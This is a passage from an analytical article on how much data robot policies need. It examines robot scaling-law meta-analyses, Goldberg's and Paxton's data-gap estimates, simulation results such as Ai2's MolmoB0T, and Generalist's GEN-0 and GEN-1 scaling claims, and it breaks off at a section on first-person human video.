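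Sartor and Thompson also calculated averages using only the fits with an R² above 0.7. (R² is the share of the variation in the results that the curve accounts for.) This raises the unfamiliar mean from 0.155 to 0.215 and cuts the multiplier from 2.8 million to about 45,000. The familiar mean stays the same because all 15 of its fits have an R² above 0.7.

The filter favours experiments in which more data helped, so the higher figure is not necessarily more reliable. When more data make hardly any difference, the failure rate varies by chance, the curve explains little of the variation, and R² is low. The filter removed nine fits for unfamiliar conditions, eight of which had exponents of 0.04 or less. This excludes much of the evidence that extra data sometimes help very little in unfamiliar conditions.

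### How much the 131 fits can support

The 131 fits are far from independent. They come from 20 papers, and the CLIPort paper alone supplies 43 of them. The interval around the overall mean is calculated as if each fit were a separate piece of evidence. If there were only about 20 separate pieces, the interval would widen to roughly 0.17 to 0.38, and the multiplier for going from 10% to 1% would be between about 430 and 760,000.

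The typical experiment also spans only a tenfold range of data, and at the median exponent, failures fall by about 40% over that range. The multiplier of 41,000 comes from extending such a curve another four and a half orders of magnitude, assuming the slope stays constant.

A good fit within the tested range is weak support for extrapolating beyond it. The equation has three adjustable numbers (the constant, the exponent and the floor), so it can often pass exactly through three points even when they are mostly noise. Eighteen of the fits have an R² of 1.00, which is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

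*RoboJEPA* used a stricter test for its curves relating computing power to prediction error. It fitted candidate formulas to results from models with between 22 million and 2 billion parameters, then chose the one that best predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The same could be done with demonstrations, by fitting a curve to the smaller datasets and checking it against the largest, but three data points are too few for this.

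The choice of experiments probably raises the average too. Researchers often vary the amount of data to show that their method benefits from it, and results that show no improvement are less likely to appear in a paper. Discarding exponents below 0 also raises the average, although discarding those above 1 lowers it.

However, many of the exponents may be lower than careful data collection would achieve. *Physical AI* notes that robot trajectories are highly correlated, so much of a robot dataset acts like repeated data. Adding more recordings of the same scenes would then give a low exponent. Lin and colleagues counted new objects and environments rather than recordings, which may be why their exponents were higher.

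Later work supports a power law more than it supports any particular exponent. On three simulated tasks, *The Curse of Precision* (2026) again found a power law between the number of demonstrations and the failure rate, which matters most in applications that need high reliability. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2025) also found power laws for prediction error in imitation learning, but reported that the coefficients depended heavily on the task, the network's design and the software that splits images into tokens. If exponents vary this much within a single research project, much of the spread among the 131 is probably real. Collecting more papers would make the average more precise, but it would not make it a good guide to any one robot.

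### The case for using the averages anyway

When a team budgets for data collection before it can measure its own exponent, an average over 20 papers is a better starting guess than the exponent from a single successful experiment, because such experiments are the most likely to have unusually steep curves. It is also a better guess than the language exponent, which measures something else. The average describes failures at a task rather than errors in predicting motions, so it is closer to what a user of the robot cares about.

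The overall averages also changed little between versions of the study. The earlier version had 98 data-scaling fits for robot models, with a mean exponent of 0.271 and a median of 0.217. The later version has a third more fits, although most of its fits also appear in the earlier one. No newer meta-analysis seems to have replaced the study, and *Teach and Grow* still cited it in 2026 as evidence that robots improve systematically with scale.

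Sartor and Thompson present scaling laws as a way to predict performance and estimate the resources needed to reach a target. But they acknowledge that most of the experiments have few data points, that the tasks differ in difficulty, and that robotics has no common benchmark for comparing results. Their averages are safer for estimating the benefit of the next increase in data than for calculating the total a policy would need. Suppose a robot fails 30% of the time and its owners can afford to collect ten times as much data. If the failure rate can keep falling toward zero, it would drop to 12% with the average exponent for familiar conditions and 21% with the one for unfamiliar conditions. The owners could plan around either result, then measure their own exponent once they had the data.

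## Matching a language model's training data: 100,000 years or less than one

The alternative to extending a scaling curve is to calculate how long robots would need to record as much data as a language model trains on. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, estimated 100,000 years. Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher who writes the newsletter It Can Think, made a similar calculation and got 0.7 years.

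### Goldberg's 100,000 years

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (*Science Robotics*, August 2025), Goldberg estimated that a person would take on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the data behind a modern vision-language model, a language model that also takes in images. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had produced it in under a year. At that rate, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would arrive in 100,000 years.

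Goldberg's source for converting tokens to time is a November 2024 post on X by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5. Goldberg described the comparison in a podcast interview, A3's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025). Physical Intelligence had recorded 10,000 hours of teleoperation, which Goldberg called one year. A person reads a book in perhaps two hours, and at roughly that speed the training data for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, would take about 1.2 billion hours to read, or 120,000 years.

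A calendar year has 8,766 hours, so 1.2 billion hours is about 137,000 years. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 gives exactly 120,000, which makes the figure a ratio between two datasets. Goldberg also described the gap as a ratio, 100,000 times, when he announced *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the "Data Gap"* (November 2025), a talk at MIT. The ratio is safer to quote than the years because it implies nothing about how fast people will collect data.

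In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words per minute, or 23,400 tokens per hour. At that rate, 1.2 billion hours of reading would cover roughly 28 trillion tokens if the whole corpus were text. Sawtell-Rickson's own total is 100 million hours, or only about 2.3 trillion tokens. He converts those hours to 20,000 years, which implies 5,000 hours of reading a year, or nearly 14 hours a day. The same method can therefore give 20,000 or 137,000 years, depending on the language model and the number of hours read each day.

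The conversion from tokens to time is even less exact for images. At a reading speed of 23,400 tokens an hour, or 6.5 per second, an image that software splits into 300 tokens would count as 46 seconds of viewing. People usually recognize what is in a picture within a second, and counting each image as one second would shrink the image part of the total by a factor of 46.

A more basic problem is also that the gap depends on human reading speed, which doesn't affect how much a neural network learns from a page. If everyone read twice as fast, the gap would halve, but a robot would need just as much data.

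In the podcast, Goldberg called the comparison "somewhat naive" and said he didn't believe it would take 100,000 years. But he would bet against capable humanoid robots within two years, and isn't sure that ten will be enough.

### Paxton's 0.7 years

In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, Paxton starts with a smaller corpus, the 2 trillion tokens behind Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. He assumes that a robot records 10 camera frames a second and that each frame is worth one useful token. The rest is arithmetic:

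1. At 10 tokens a second, 2 trillion tokens take 200 billion seconds. A year has 31,557,600 seconds, so this is 6,338 years of continuous recording. (Paxton gives 6,377, a small slip that disappears in the later rounding.)
2. No robot records something useful every second. Paxton multiplies by ten to allow for this, then rounds up to 70,000 robot-years.
3. A fleet of 1,000 robots would need 70 years.
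4. Ten years of simulated data for every year of robot data cut this to 7 years.
5. Another ten years of human video for every year of robot data cut it to 0.7.

Paxton expects the fleet to cost about a billion dollars and says Figure and Tesla might be able to afford it. He acknowledges that his inputs are weak and invites readers to change them.

Before the last three steps, the two estimates are surprisingly close, at 70,000 and 120,000 years. This is mostly a coincidence. Paxton's corpus is about a fourteenth the size of the one implied by Goldberg's hours, but his tenfold allowance for idle time makes up most of the difference. The full gap between 120,000 years and 0.7 years breaks down as follows:

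| Where Paxton's calculation differs | Effect on the time |
|---|---|
| 56 million useful hours to match a language model, instead of 1.2 billion | 22 times shorter |
| Rounding up to 70,000 robot-years | 1.1 times longer |
| 1,000 robots, each recording 2.4 useful hours a day, instead of 10,000 hours a year in total | 88 times shorter |
| Simulated data | 10 times shorter |
| Human video | 10 times shorter |
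| All of these together | about 170,000 times shorter |

The fleet is the least controversial of these differences, because it changes only how fast the data arrive. Physical Intelligence was already collecting faster than Goldberg's rate of one year of data per calendar year. AI Engineer (2025), summarizing a talk by the company, reports about 10,000 hours of successful episodes after six months. A larger budget would raise the rate, although Paxton stresses that the robots would have to work on many tasks in many places.

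The other rows change the amount of data required. In Paxton's scenario, the fleet records about 610,000 useful hours in 0.7 years, roughly a two-thousandth of Goldberg's 1.2 billion. Most of that reduction comes from simulation and human video, and the rest from matching the training data of a smaller language model.

### How many tokens are in a robot's camera frame

Paxton deliberately discounts robot data by assuming one useful token per frame. As he points out, software splits a single image into at least hundreds of tokens. Some discount is clearly right, because consecutive frames from a robot are nearly identical, and a thousand frames of the same half-folded towel teach a policy much less than a thousand different sentences teach a language model. But nobody has measured how large the discount should be.

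The choice matters enormously. The table below applies different values to the 10,000 hours that Physical Intelligence had recorded, at 10 frames a second from one camera:

| Useful tokens per frame | Tokens in 10,000 hours | Data needed to reach 28 trillion tokens | Continuous recording for 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 million | 78,000 times as much | 6,338 years |
| 30 | 10.8 billion | 2,600 times as much | 211 years |
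| 300 | 108 billion | 260 times as much | 21 years |

The gap is close to Goldberg's 100,000 times if each frame counts as one token, but it falls to 260 times if each frame of the same recordings counts as 300 tokens. A second or third camera would reduce it further.

The frame rate causes a similar problem. A robot that samples 50 times a second produces five times as many tokens as one that samples 10 times a second, even if both make the same movement in front of the same cameras. Interconnects' *A realistic path to robotic foundation models* estimates that a trillion tokens would take about 40,000 robot-years at 50 samples per second and one token per sample, though it warns that the assumption is imprecise. Those inputs give 634 years of continuous recording, so the total would reach 40,000 only if each robot recorded for about 23 minutes a day.

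### Whether a robot needs a corpus that large

Both calculations assume that a robot needs as much data as a language model. Goldberg gives a reason to think it might need even more. A sentence is a single sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, whereas a robot has to turn a stream of images into coordinated motions of many joints, and this harder problem may take more examples to learn.

But the size of a language corpus isn't the minimum amount of data needed for generality. Developers keep adding text because more text keeps improving the models, and a model trained on 2 trillion tokens can already discuss almost any subject. If Paxton had chosen a 28-trillion-token corpus, his answer would have been about 10 years instead of 0.7, without any new information about robots.

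Robot policies also inherit much of what language models have learned. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), builds a robot policy on a vision-language model already trained on a large set of images and text. The policy picked up objects from classes missing from its robot data about as well as objects from classes it had seen. Ai2's researchers think the vision-language model may be responsible, in which case a policy needn't learn from robot data what a mug looks like. An estimate that requires robot data to match the entire language corpus would then count that knowledge twice, and would also include much law, history and computer code that a robot doesn't need to load a dishwasher.

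These are reasons to doubt the premise, but they don't give a better estimate. The robot still has to learn about contact, weight and slipping, and text contains little information about them.

Roboticists disagree about whether any amount of data will be enough. In May 2025, six of them debated the question at ICRA, a large robotics conference, with Goldberg as moderator. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate as *"Data will solve robotics and automation: True or false?"*, alongside Goldberg's editorial. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes the arguments.

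Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, both of MIT, argued for data. Rus said that equations from physics work well in controlled settings but can't capture tasks like folding laundry. Her laboratory records volunteers as they cook, including their gaze and fingertip pressure, partly to capture rare events that a programmer wouldn't think of. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes without being programmed to.

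Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University argued for mathematical models. Kaelbling was concerned about safety, because a system that nobody understands may work for a while and then suddenly fail. Billard argued that real robot data are scarce and tasks vary without limit, so adding data without any underlying structure may produce a brittle robot. Park added that knowledge of motion and force can guide which data to collect. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining models with data, and cited robots trained on raw data that struggled with unusual cases a physics-informed model could anticipate.

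Tedrake's apples are good evidence that data can replace some hand-written rules, but one family of tasks can't show that data can replace all of them. If Billard and Park are right, built-in structure would reduce the amount of data a robot needs, and a comparison with language models wouldn't account for that. Tedrake thinks robotics will probably need both data and models. Paxton sided with data in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, with the qualification "eventually". He expects human demonstrations to run out at some point, after which robots will have to improve through their own practice.

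### How far simulation replaces robot data

Paxton lowered his estimate of how much simulation reduces the need for real data from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. He took the larger number from a study by Maddukuri and colleagues, which by his account combined 10 real demonstrations of a task with 1,000 simulated ones. This ratio describes the training mixture. How much real data the simulated demonstrations replaced depends on how many real demonstrations would have produced the same performance on their own, which might have been 20 or 1,000. The ratio of less than 8 to 1 in *Physical AI* does measure how much real data simulation replaced, but only on four closely matched tasks.

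Goldberg is more sceptical of simulation. It has worked very well for flying, walking and backflips, but he considers it notoriously unreliable for manipulation. When a gripper closes on an object, the outcome depends on friction from microscopic surface features and on tiny deformations that are hard to measure. A simulated grasp may look right but be off by a fraction of a millimetre, which can be enough to drop a glass of water.

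Ai2 tested this view in March 2026 by training robot policies without any real robot data. Its software started with pre-built virtual houses, added objects, and varied the lighting, surface textures, friction and camera positions. A scripted planner worked out a grasp and a path for the robot. If the robot dropped the object, it tried again, and the software discarded any episode that ended in failure. This produced 1.7 million demonstrations, or 5,704 hours, from 94,200 virtual environments.

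About 4,840 of those hours were for a robot arm on a fixed base. The researchers tested the resulting policy on real arms in four rooms, where the task was to put everyday objects in or on containers. The policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 trials, compared with 39.2% for a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data. So Goldberg's verdict now looks too broad, at least for picking up rigid objects.

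The result does not show that an hour of simulation is worth two or more hours of real data. The π0.5 recordings cover many kinds of task, while Ai2's simulated data for the arm consisted entirely of picking and placing, which is what the test measured. The network also mattered. A network with the design of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, succeeded 46.5% of the time when Ai2 trained it on the simulated data. With 120 trials each, that is not clearly better than π0.5. Switching to a different network and training procedure accounted for 33 percentage points of the headline result.

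The rest of the evidence is weaker. On a wheeled robot with two arms, a policy trained only to open doors succeeded 77.7% of the time in simulation. On three real doors, it grasped the handle in 4 of 9 trials and opened the door in 2, though hardware faults interfered with the tests. Nine trials are too few for a precise success rate, but they give no reason to assume the simulated rate would hold in the real world.

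*MolmoB0T* also tested which kinds of simulated variety help. Performance improved as the number of picking demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same set of environments. Adding environments while keeping the number of demonstrations fixed made little difference, which is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found with real rooms. Perhaps this is because Ai2's software already varied the lights and textures within each environment, so even a few houses contained a lot of visual variety. Each real-world result in this comparison came from only 30 trials, but the comparison suggests that a scaling law based on real environments can't be applied directly to a count of simulated ones.

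Simulated data are cheap enough that volume is not the main obstacle. Ai2 used 100 graphics processors to generate 88 hours of robot data every hour, at $2 to $5 per hour of data. At those prices, the 56 million useful hours in Paxton's calculation would cost $110 million to $280 million. Ten thousand processors could produce them in about nine months.

Task variety is much harder to get. Ai2's data cover six kinds of task, while DROID, with only 350 hours, covers 86. Somebody has to write a planner for each new simulated task, and the simulator has to reproduce the physics. *MolmoB0T* uses only rigid objects and objects with hinged or sliding parts, such as doors and drawers. It leaves out cloth and other soft objects, as well as tasks that depend on precise contact, because current simulators don't handle them well enough. That excludes laundry, much of cooking, and pushing a plug into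 a socket.

A virtual robot could instead learn by trial and error, without a scripted planner. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail this way. Rewarding only complete success didn't work, because the robot almost never succeeded by chance. With hand-designed rewards for partial progress, it learned after 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. Adding 25 human demonstrations cut the training time to about six hours and improved the technique.

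Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the Ai2 project, told Understanding AI that his group was betting that enough variety in simulation would overcome its differences from reality. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, takes a similar view, but most of the experts interviewed for the article don't share their optimism. *MolmoB0T* makes a more modest claim than its headline result might suggest. It proposes using simulation for interactions that are easy to simulate, so that real data collection can concentrate on the rest.

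### Whether the savings multiply

Paxton divides by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, for a hundredfold reduction. But one year of robot data, ten years of simulation and ten years of human video total only 21 years, even if each simulated or video year were worth a full year of robot data. To reach 100 with ten years of simulation, he would need 89 years of human video.

| How the sources combine | Reduction in robot data | Time with 1,000 robots |
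|---|---|---|
| Savings multiply, as Paxton assumes | 100 times | 0.7 years |
| Years add up, all equally useful | 21 times | 3.3 years |
| Years add up, a simulated year is worth an eighth of a robot-year | 12 times | 5.7 years |
| Years add up, simulated and video years are each worth an eighth | 3.5 times | 20 years |
| No savings | none | 70 years |

The one-eighth for simulation comes from the ratio in *Physical AI*. Applying it to human video is only an illustration, because the gains from video depend on how much of it there is and how a model uses it. By Paxton's own ratios, the answer should be at least three years. This is still short, and he does say elsewhere in the essay that the full corpus might take "just a few years".

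Multiplication would make sense if simulation and video removed different parts of the problem. For example, video might show a robot which tasks people do and in what order, while simulation taught it to move its arm without hitting anything. Paxton recognizes that this may not be how it works, and asks what happens if the hard part of robotics is the physical interaction between the gripper and the world. Simulation gets this interaction slightly wrong, and ordinary video doesn't record the forces, so both would leave the same part of the problem unsolved.

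In that case, the time depends mainly on how much of the data has to come from real robots. Paxton's fleet needs 7 years if the share is 10% and 35 years if it is half, however much simulation and video it has. His figure of 0.7 years requires a share of 1%. Ai2's result suggests that the share could be close to zero for putting a banana in a bowl, but nobody has shown that a share near 1% is enough for threading a needle or dressing a patient.

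### Robots that record while they work

Goldberg doesn't trust simulation or video to close the gap, so he proposes collecting the missing data from robots doing commercial work. But a robot must already be fairly good before anyone will pay for it, which Pathak calls a chicken-and-egg problem.

Goldberg proposes what he calls good old-fashioned engineering. A company splits a job into parts and uses established methods for the parts engineers already understand, such as calculating the joint angles that bring a gripper to a given point or planning a path around an obstacle. It uses learned networks for the rest. Because engineers can test and repair each part separately, they can make the whole system reliable enough to sell before a general-purpose policy exists. Once in use, the system records data that improve its performance and help it learn related tasks.

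His examples are Waymo's robot taxis, which call on remote human operators in unfamiliar situations, and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. Those machines have recorded 22 years of data. In the podcast he said that success rates above 90% were enough to make sorting worthwhile, because dropping a parcel does very little harm. Dropping a tray of hot soup is more serious, so he would move from warehouses to factories, then to hospitals, and only then into homes. He again predicts steady progress from one application to the next, instead of a sudden leap, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

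The plan avoids the problem of inaccurate physics because the robots record real events. Its weakness is that paying jobs tend to be repetitive. Paxton notes that factories had more than four million robot arms in 2023. If each recorded eight hours a day, they would reach Goldberg's 1.2 billion hours in less than six weeks, but a policy trained on that welding and spraying data still couldn't clear a table.

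## Generalist AI's law from 270,000 hours of manipulation data

Goldberg and Paxton based their targets on language models and had no robot scaling curve to work from. The robotics company Generalist AI published such a curve in November 2025, in a blog post called *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The company had trained its GEN-0 models on 270,000 hours of manipulation data from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, 27 times the 10,000 hours in Goldberg's comparison.

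When Generalist announced its next model, GEN-1, in April 2026, it said that the pretraining data for both models came from people wearing low-cost recording devices and included no robot data. An hour of this data is closer to an hour with a handheld gripper than to an hour of teleoperation, so the factor of 27 compares two different kinds of data.

### The experiment

Generalist pretrained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of the data. It then post-trained each copy on the same additional data, which covered 16 sets of tasks at once, including building with Lego and packing fast food. It measured how well each copy predicted the next actions in recordings held out of training. More pretraining data lowered the prediction error on all 16 sets. Different people had collected the pretraining and post-training data in different places, so the improvement can't come from the model having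 already seen the test rooms.

For some tasks, the company also tested the policies on robots in blind comparisons. With only 5.6 hours of task-specific data, average success rose with the amount of pretraining. Increasing the task data about a hundredfold, to more than 550 hours, still helped after the full 270,000 hours of pretraining. The policies trained on both full datasets performed best, and their success rates peaked at 99% on certain tasks.

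### What the law predicts

The law that Generalist fitted covers prediction error and not the robots' success:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error on a given set of tasks after post-training, and D is the number of action trajectories in the pretraining data. D_c is a constant in the same units. The formula is the usual power law with an error floor of zero. The text of the post gives no values for D_c or α, so readers can't calculate from the formula alone how much data a target error would require.

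Generalist has the constants, so it can calculate how much data a chosen error requires. Its example is Clothes Handling, a task that involves sorting, untangling, buttoning and hanging clothes in a real workplace. Generalist extends the curve to predict the error after pretraining on 1 billion action trajectories. How far this extrapolates depends on the length of a trajectory, which the post doesn't state.

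| Assumed length of a trajectory | Hours in 1 billion trajectories | Compared with 270,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 278,000 | about the same |
| 6 seconds | 1.7 million | 6 times |
| 21 seconds | 5.8 million | 22 times |

The demonstrations Generalist used to teach a later model new tasks averaged six seconds, and episodes in *RoboDojo* average 21 seconds. If a trajectory is a one-second snippet, the forecast of a billion comes to about 278,000 hours, barely more than the 270,000 hours Generalist already had.

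The missing floor would matter in a longer extrapolation. *GE-Act 2.0*, from the robot maker AgiBot, points out that the same scene and instruction may allow several correct behaviours, while a demonstration records only one. A model that predicts a different correct motion is still scored as having made an error, so some prediction error should remain however much data the model is trained on.

Generalist also uses the law to estimate how much less task-specific data a policy needs when it is pretrained on more data. The formula holds for a fixed amount of task-specific data, so the company can fit one curve for policies trained on a little of that data and another for policies trained on more. The gap between the curves shows how much extra pretraining data can replace a given amount of task-specific data.

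Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times as much task data lowers the error by 30%, and that α is 0.2. Getting the same reduction from pretraining takes

(1/0.7)^(1/0.2) ≈ 6

times as much pretraining data, or 1.6 million hours instead of 270,000. For one task this is a terrible bargain. But the pretraining is shared. If it saved 50 hours of robot data on every task, it would break even at about 27,000 tasks, and sooner if wearable recordings are cheaper per hour than robot ones. A company that wants one policy for everything has a reason to pay for pretraining that a company with a single packing line does not.

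### A small model can make the requirement infinite

The law applies only to models above a certain size. Generalist tested models of different sizes on a long task it had kept out of training. Those with 1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) soon stopped improving as pretraining continued, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company calls the stall "ossification", a term from research on language models, where the effect had appeared in networks roughly a hundred times smaller.

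A standard formula from language modelling shows what this does to a data estimate. Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025), a report on a robot model called Lumo-1, quotes it in different letters:

error = B/D^α + C/N^γ + floor

N is the number of parameters, and B, C and γ are fitted constants. The middle term depends only on the model, so for a given model it acts as a second floor. Solving for the data gives

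D = (B / (target − floor − C/N^γ))^(1/α)

The hours of data a generalist needs can't be determined without knowing the model's size. Suppose the target error is 0.10 and the floor is 0.02. If a small model's own error term is 0.09, the total is already 0.11, and no amount of data will reach the target. A larger model with a term of 0.04 leaves 0.04 for the error from limited data. A still larger model with a term of 0.02 leaves 0.06, which at α = 0.3 cuts the data requirement by a factor of about 3.9.

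Generalist describes the difference between its small and large models as a "phase transition". However, the small model's curve would flatten under the formula even without a sudden change, and the post mentions no model sizes between 1 and 6 billion parameters. The evidence supports the conclusion that 1 billion parameters were too few for this data, but it doesn't show that there is a threshold.

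A model can also be too large for its data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained a model with 5 billion parameters on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of about 20,000 hours of handheld-gripper recordings. On the two smallest subsets, roughly 2,500 and 5,000 hours, validation error fell and then rose again during training. This is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of more general patterns. Among models of 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters trained on all 20,000 hours, the larger ones predicted actions better. *RoboJEPA* likewise found that the best size of world model depended on the computing budget. A curve measured with one model size may therefore have the wrong slope at both ends, because the model is too big for the smallest datasets and too small for the largest.

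### Whether data are still the limit

The experiment in Generalist's GEN-0 post shows that data were still limiting its policies, since prediction error was still falling as the company added pretraining data and success was still rising as it added task data. Yet in a heading in the same post, Generalist claims that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The claim is defensible if it refers to the company's own supply, because Generalist was already recording more than 10,000 new hours a week.

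Outsiders can't check much of this. The dataset is private, so another laboratory could not repeat the experiment. The company also chose the 16 task sets and published the results on its own blog. Still, the separate collectors and blind comparisons are good practice, and an improvement on all 16 sets is harder to dismiss than an improvement on a selected few.

The post also says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. As evidence, it compares eight datasets from outside partners by pretraining models on them and then fine-tuning on ten sets of long tasks. The worst dataset gave a prediction error about 4 to 5% higher than the best. If the power law holds for this error with an exponent of 0.2, using the best dataset instead of the worst was equivalent to having roughly 20 to 25% more data, or about 50% more if the exponent is 0.1. That gain is useful but much smaller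 than what a company could get by collecting ten times as much data. The post doesn't give the sizes of the eight datasets, so volume could explain part of the difference.

One row of the comparison complicates the law, because a more varied dataset did worse on prediction error, the measure that the law uses. A mixture of two kinds of data from the same partner gave a higher error than either kind alone in all three groups of tasks. The mixture did better than either on a second measure, which rises when a model proposes motions unlike the recorded ones.

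### Measuring success instead

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, trained a policy called LingBot-VLA on teleoperation data from nine types of two-armed robot. They varied the pretraining data from 3,000 to about 20,000 hours and tested the resulting policies on 25 tasks. The success rate and the share of steps completed both rose consistently, with no sign of levelling off, and the trend was broadly the same on each of three robots.

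This supports Generalist's claim that more pretraining helps real robots, using different machines and a different kind of data. Wu, Lu and colleagues didn't fit an equation to the curve, so it can't be used to estimate how much data a policy would need. Performance was also low. On the full benchmark of 100 tasks, after post-training on 130 demonstrations per task, the better of two versions succeeded in 16.9% of trials and completed 35% of the steps. With the same post-training, π0.5 succeeded in 13.0% of trials. The tests used the same robots as the demonstrations and closely matched their conditions, so unfamiliar kitchens can't explain the failures.

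The benchmark is hard, but results varied widely between tasks. On one robot, LingBot-VLA completed one task in all 15 trials, while on many other tasks it never succeeded. The curve shows no saturation at 17% success, but that is mostly because it is still near the bottom of its range, so it is weak evidence about how much data is needed to reach 90%, let alone 99%.

The study also contains a small example of more pretraining reducing the need for task data. On eight tasks, LingBot-VLA with 80 demonstrations per task outperformed π0.5 with 130. This result can't be attributed to pretraining hours alone, since the two models also differ in design and in the robots they learned from.

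AgiBot's *GE-Act 2.0* covers a larger range of data and provides a harder test, with no post-training and with changed scenes, lighting and objects. Besides the robot that reached 44.1% success, AgiBot tested a second one, whose success rate rose from 13.4% to 31.1% as the data grew from 300 to 30,000 hours. The second robot's own recordings made up less than 2% of the data, or under 600 hours at the largest size, so most of its gain probably came from recordings of other robots, which is encouraging for pooling data.

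In terms of failure rates, a hundredfold increase in data gives exponents of about 0.09 for the first robot and 0.05 for the second, both lower than the average of 0.155 that Sartor and Thompson found for unfamiliar conditions. How well the data covered a skill strongly predicted success at it, with a correlation of 0.80. Total hours don't measure that coverage, so two datasets of 30,000 hours could lead to very different robots.

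### Why the thousandth similar hour is worth less

*Mind to Hand* uses a formula for the simplest case, in which a model trains on exactly the same recordings several times. It replaces D in the power law with a smaller, effective amount:

effective D = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant that sets how slowly repetition loses its value. A repeated hour is worth almost as much as a new one while R is small compared with R*, but as R grows, the exponential approaches zero and the effective amount levels off at U × (1 + R*).

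With R* = 5, chosen only for illustration, the passes are worth this much:

| Passes through the same data | Equivalent amount of new data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 |

Going from 10 passes to 100 adds less than the second pass did.

Astribot, the robot maker behind the report, fitted this law to a model training on pick-and-place recordings, and the law's predictions closely matched the measured validation loss. Astribot then changed the lighting and viewpoint in the validation images. A model trained on the original recordings did badly on these, while one trained on altered images and instructions did much better. Software can thus add some variety to old recordings, but it can't add a drawer that sticks or a grip that no demonstrator used.

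Two demonstrations in one kitchen are not exact copies, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, but similar demonstrations also lose some value, though less than exact copies do. If 270,000 recorded hours contained only 27,000 distinct hours, each appearing ten times, they would be worth about 140,000 distinct hours at R* = 5. Nobody has measured how much of Generalist's data is distinct, and with thousands of workplaces the share may be much higher than in this example.

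If collectors kept returning to the same places, U would stop growing and the effective amount of data would level off, much as the scores did in Lin's 16 environments. A law fitted to subsets of one collection will predict the value of more hours only if they are as varied as the earlier ones.

The formula may even overstate the value of repeating data. In the formula, repetition never reduces the effective amount of data, whereas *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* found that prolonged training on a small dataset made prediction worse.

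### GEN-1 and GEN-1.5

By April 2026 Generalist had more than 500,000 hours and a new model, GEN-1. After about one hour of robot data per task, the company reports average success of 99%, compared with 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a GEN-0 model without pretraining. The averages match the three tasks for which it published all the figures:

| Task | Without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
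| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are strong evidence for pretraining, since they compare GEN-0 with and without it. It is tempting to read the third as the scaling law at work, but the arithmetic rules that out. Failures fell from about 36% to 1% while the data grew by a factor of about 1.85. For data alone to do this, the exponent would have to be

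ln(36) / ln(1.85) ≈ 5.8

or fifteen times the average that Sartor and Thompson found for familiar conditions. Most of the improvement must have come from other changes. Generalist lists several, including more computing power, learning from the robot's own experience, human guidance and better methods for running the model. It also says that in some tests GEN-1 matched GEN-0 with a tenth of the task data, and the same changes could account for much of that saving.

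This result counts against using the law as a forecast. Extending the GEN-0 curve to 99% success would probably have given a data requirement vastly larger than what GEN-1 used, much as Paxton's and Goldberg's totals did. The reliability also seems real on at least one task. GEN-1 packed 1,800 blocks in a row without help, which a robot that failed once in 100 attempts would almost never do. But the tasks are simple and repetitive, and Generalist acknowledges that not all the tasks it tried reached 99%.

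Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a pretrained model that can learn tasks from even less task data. With one recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds in its short-term memory and no further training, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten tasks. Ten small updates to its weights, using five minutes of data per task, raised this to 83%. At five minutes each, a thousand tasks would need about 83 hours of task data. However, the tasks in the test were short and simple, and the success rate was well below what GEN-1 reached with an hour of data.

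The model had been pretraining for more than eight months, and its prediction error on held-out data was still falling. Generalist says it does not yet see where the benefit of further pretraining will level off. But the company kept changing the model's design and training methods during those months, and the post doesn't give the total hours of data, so the falling error can't be used to fit a new scaling law.

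## Human video: a law from 1,000 to 20,000 hours

Generalist published the form of its scaling law but not the constants. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, UC Berkeley and the University of Maryland, gives both for a cheaper kind of data, first-person video from head-mounted cameras. The group pretrained a robot policy on up to 20,000 hours of this video, and each doubling lowered the policy's prediction error by about the same amount.

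### From video to hand motions

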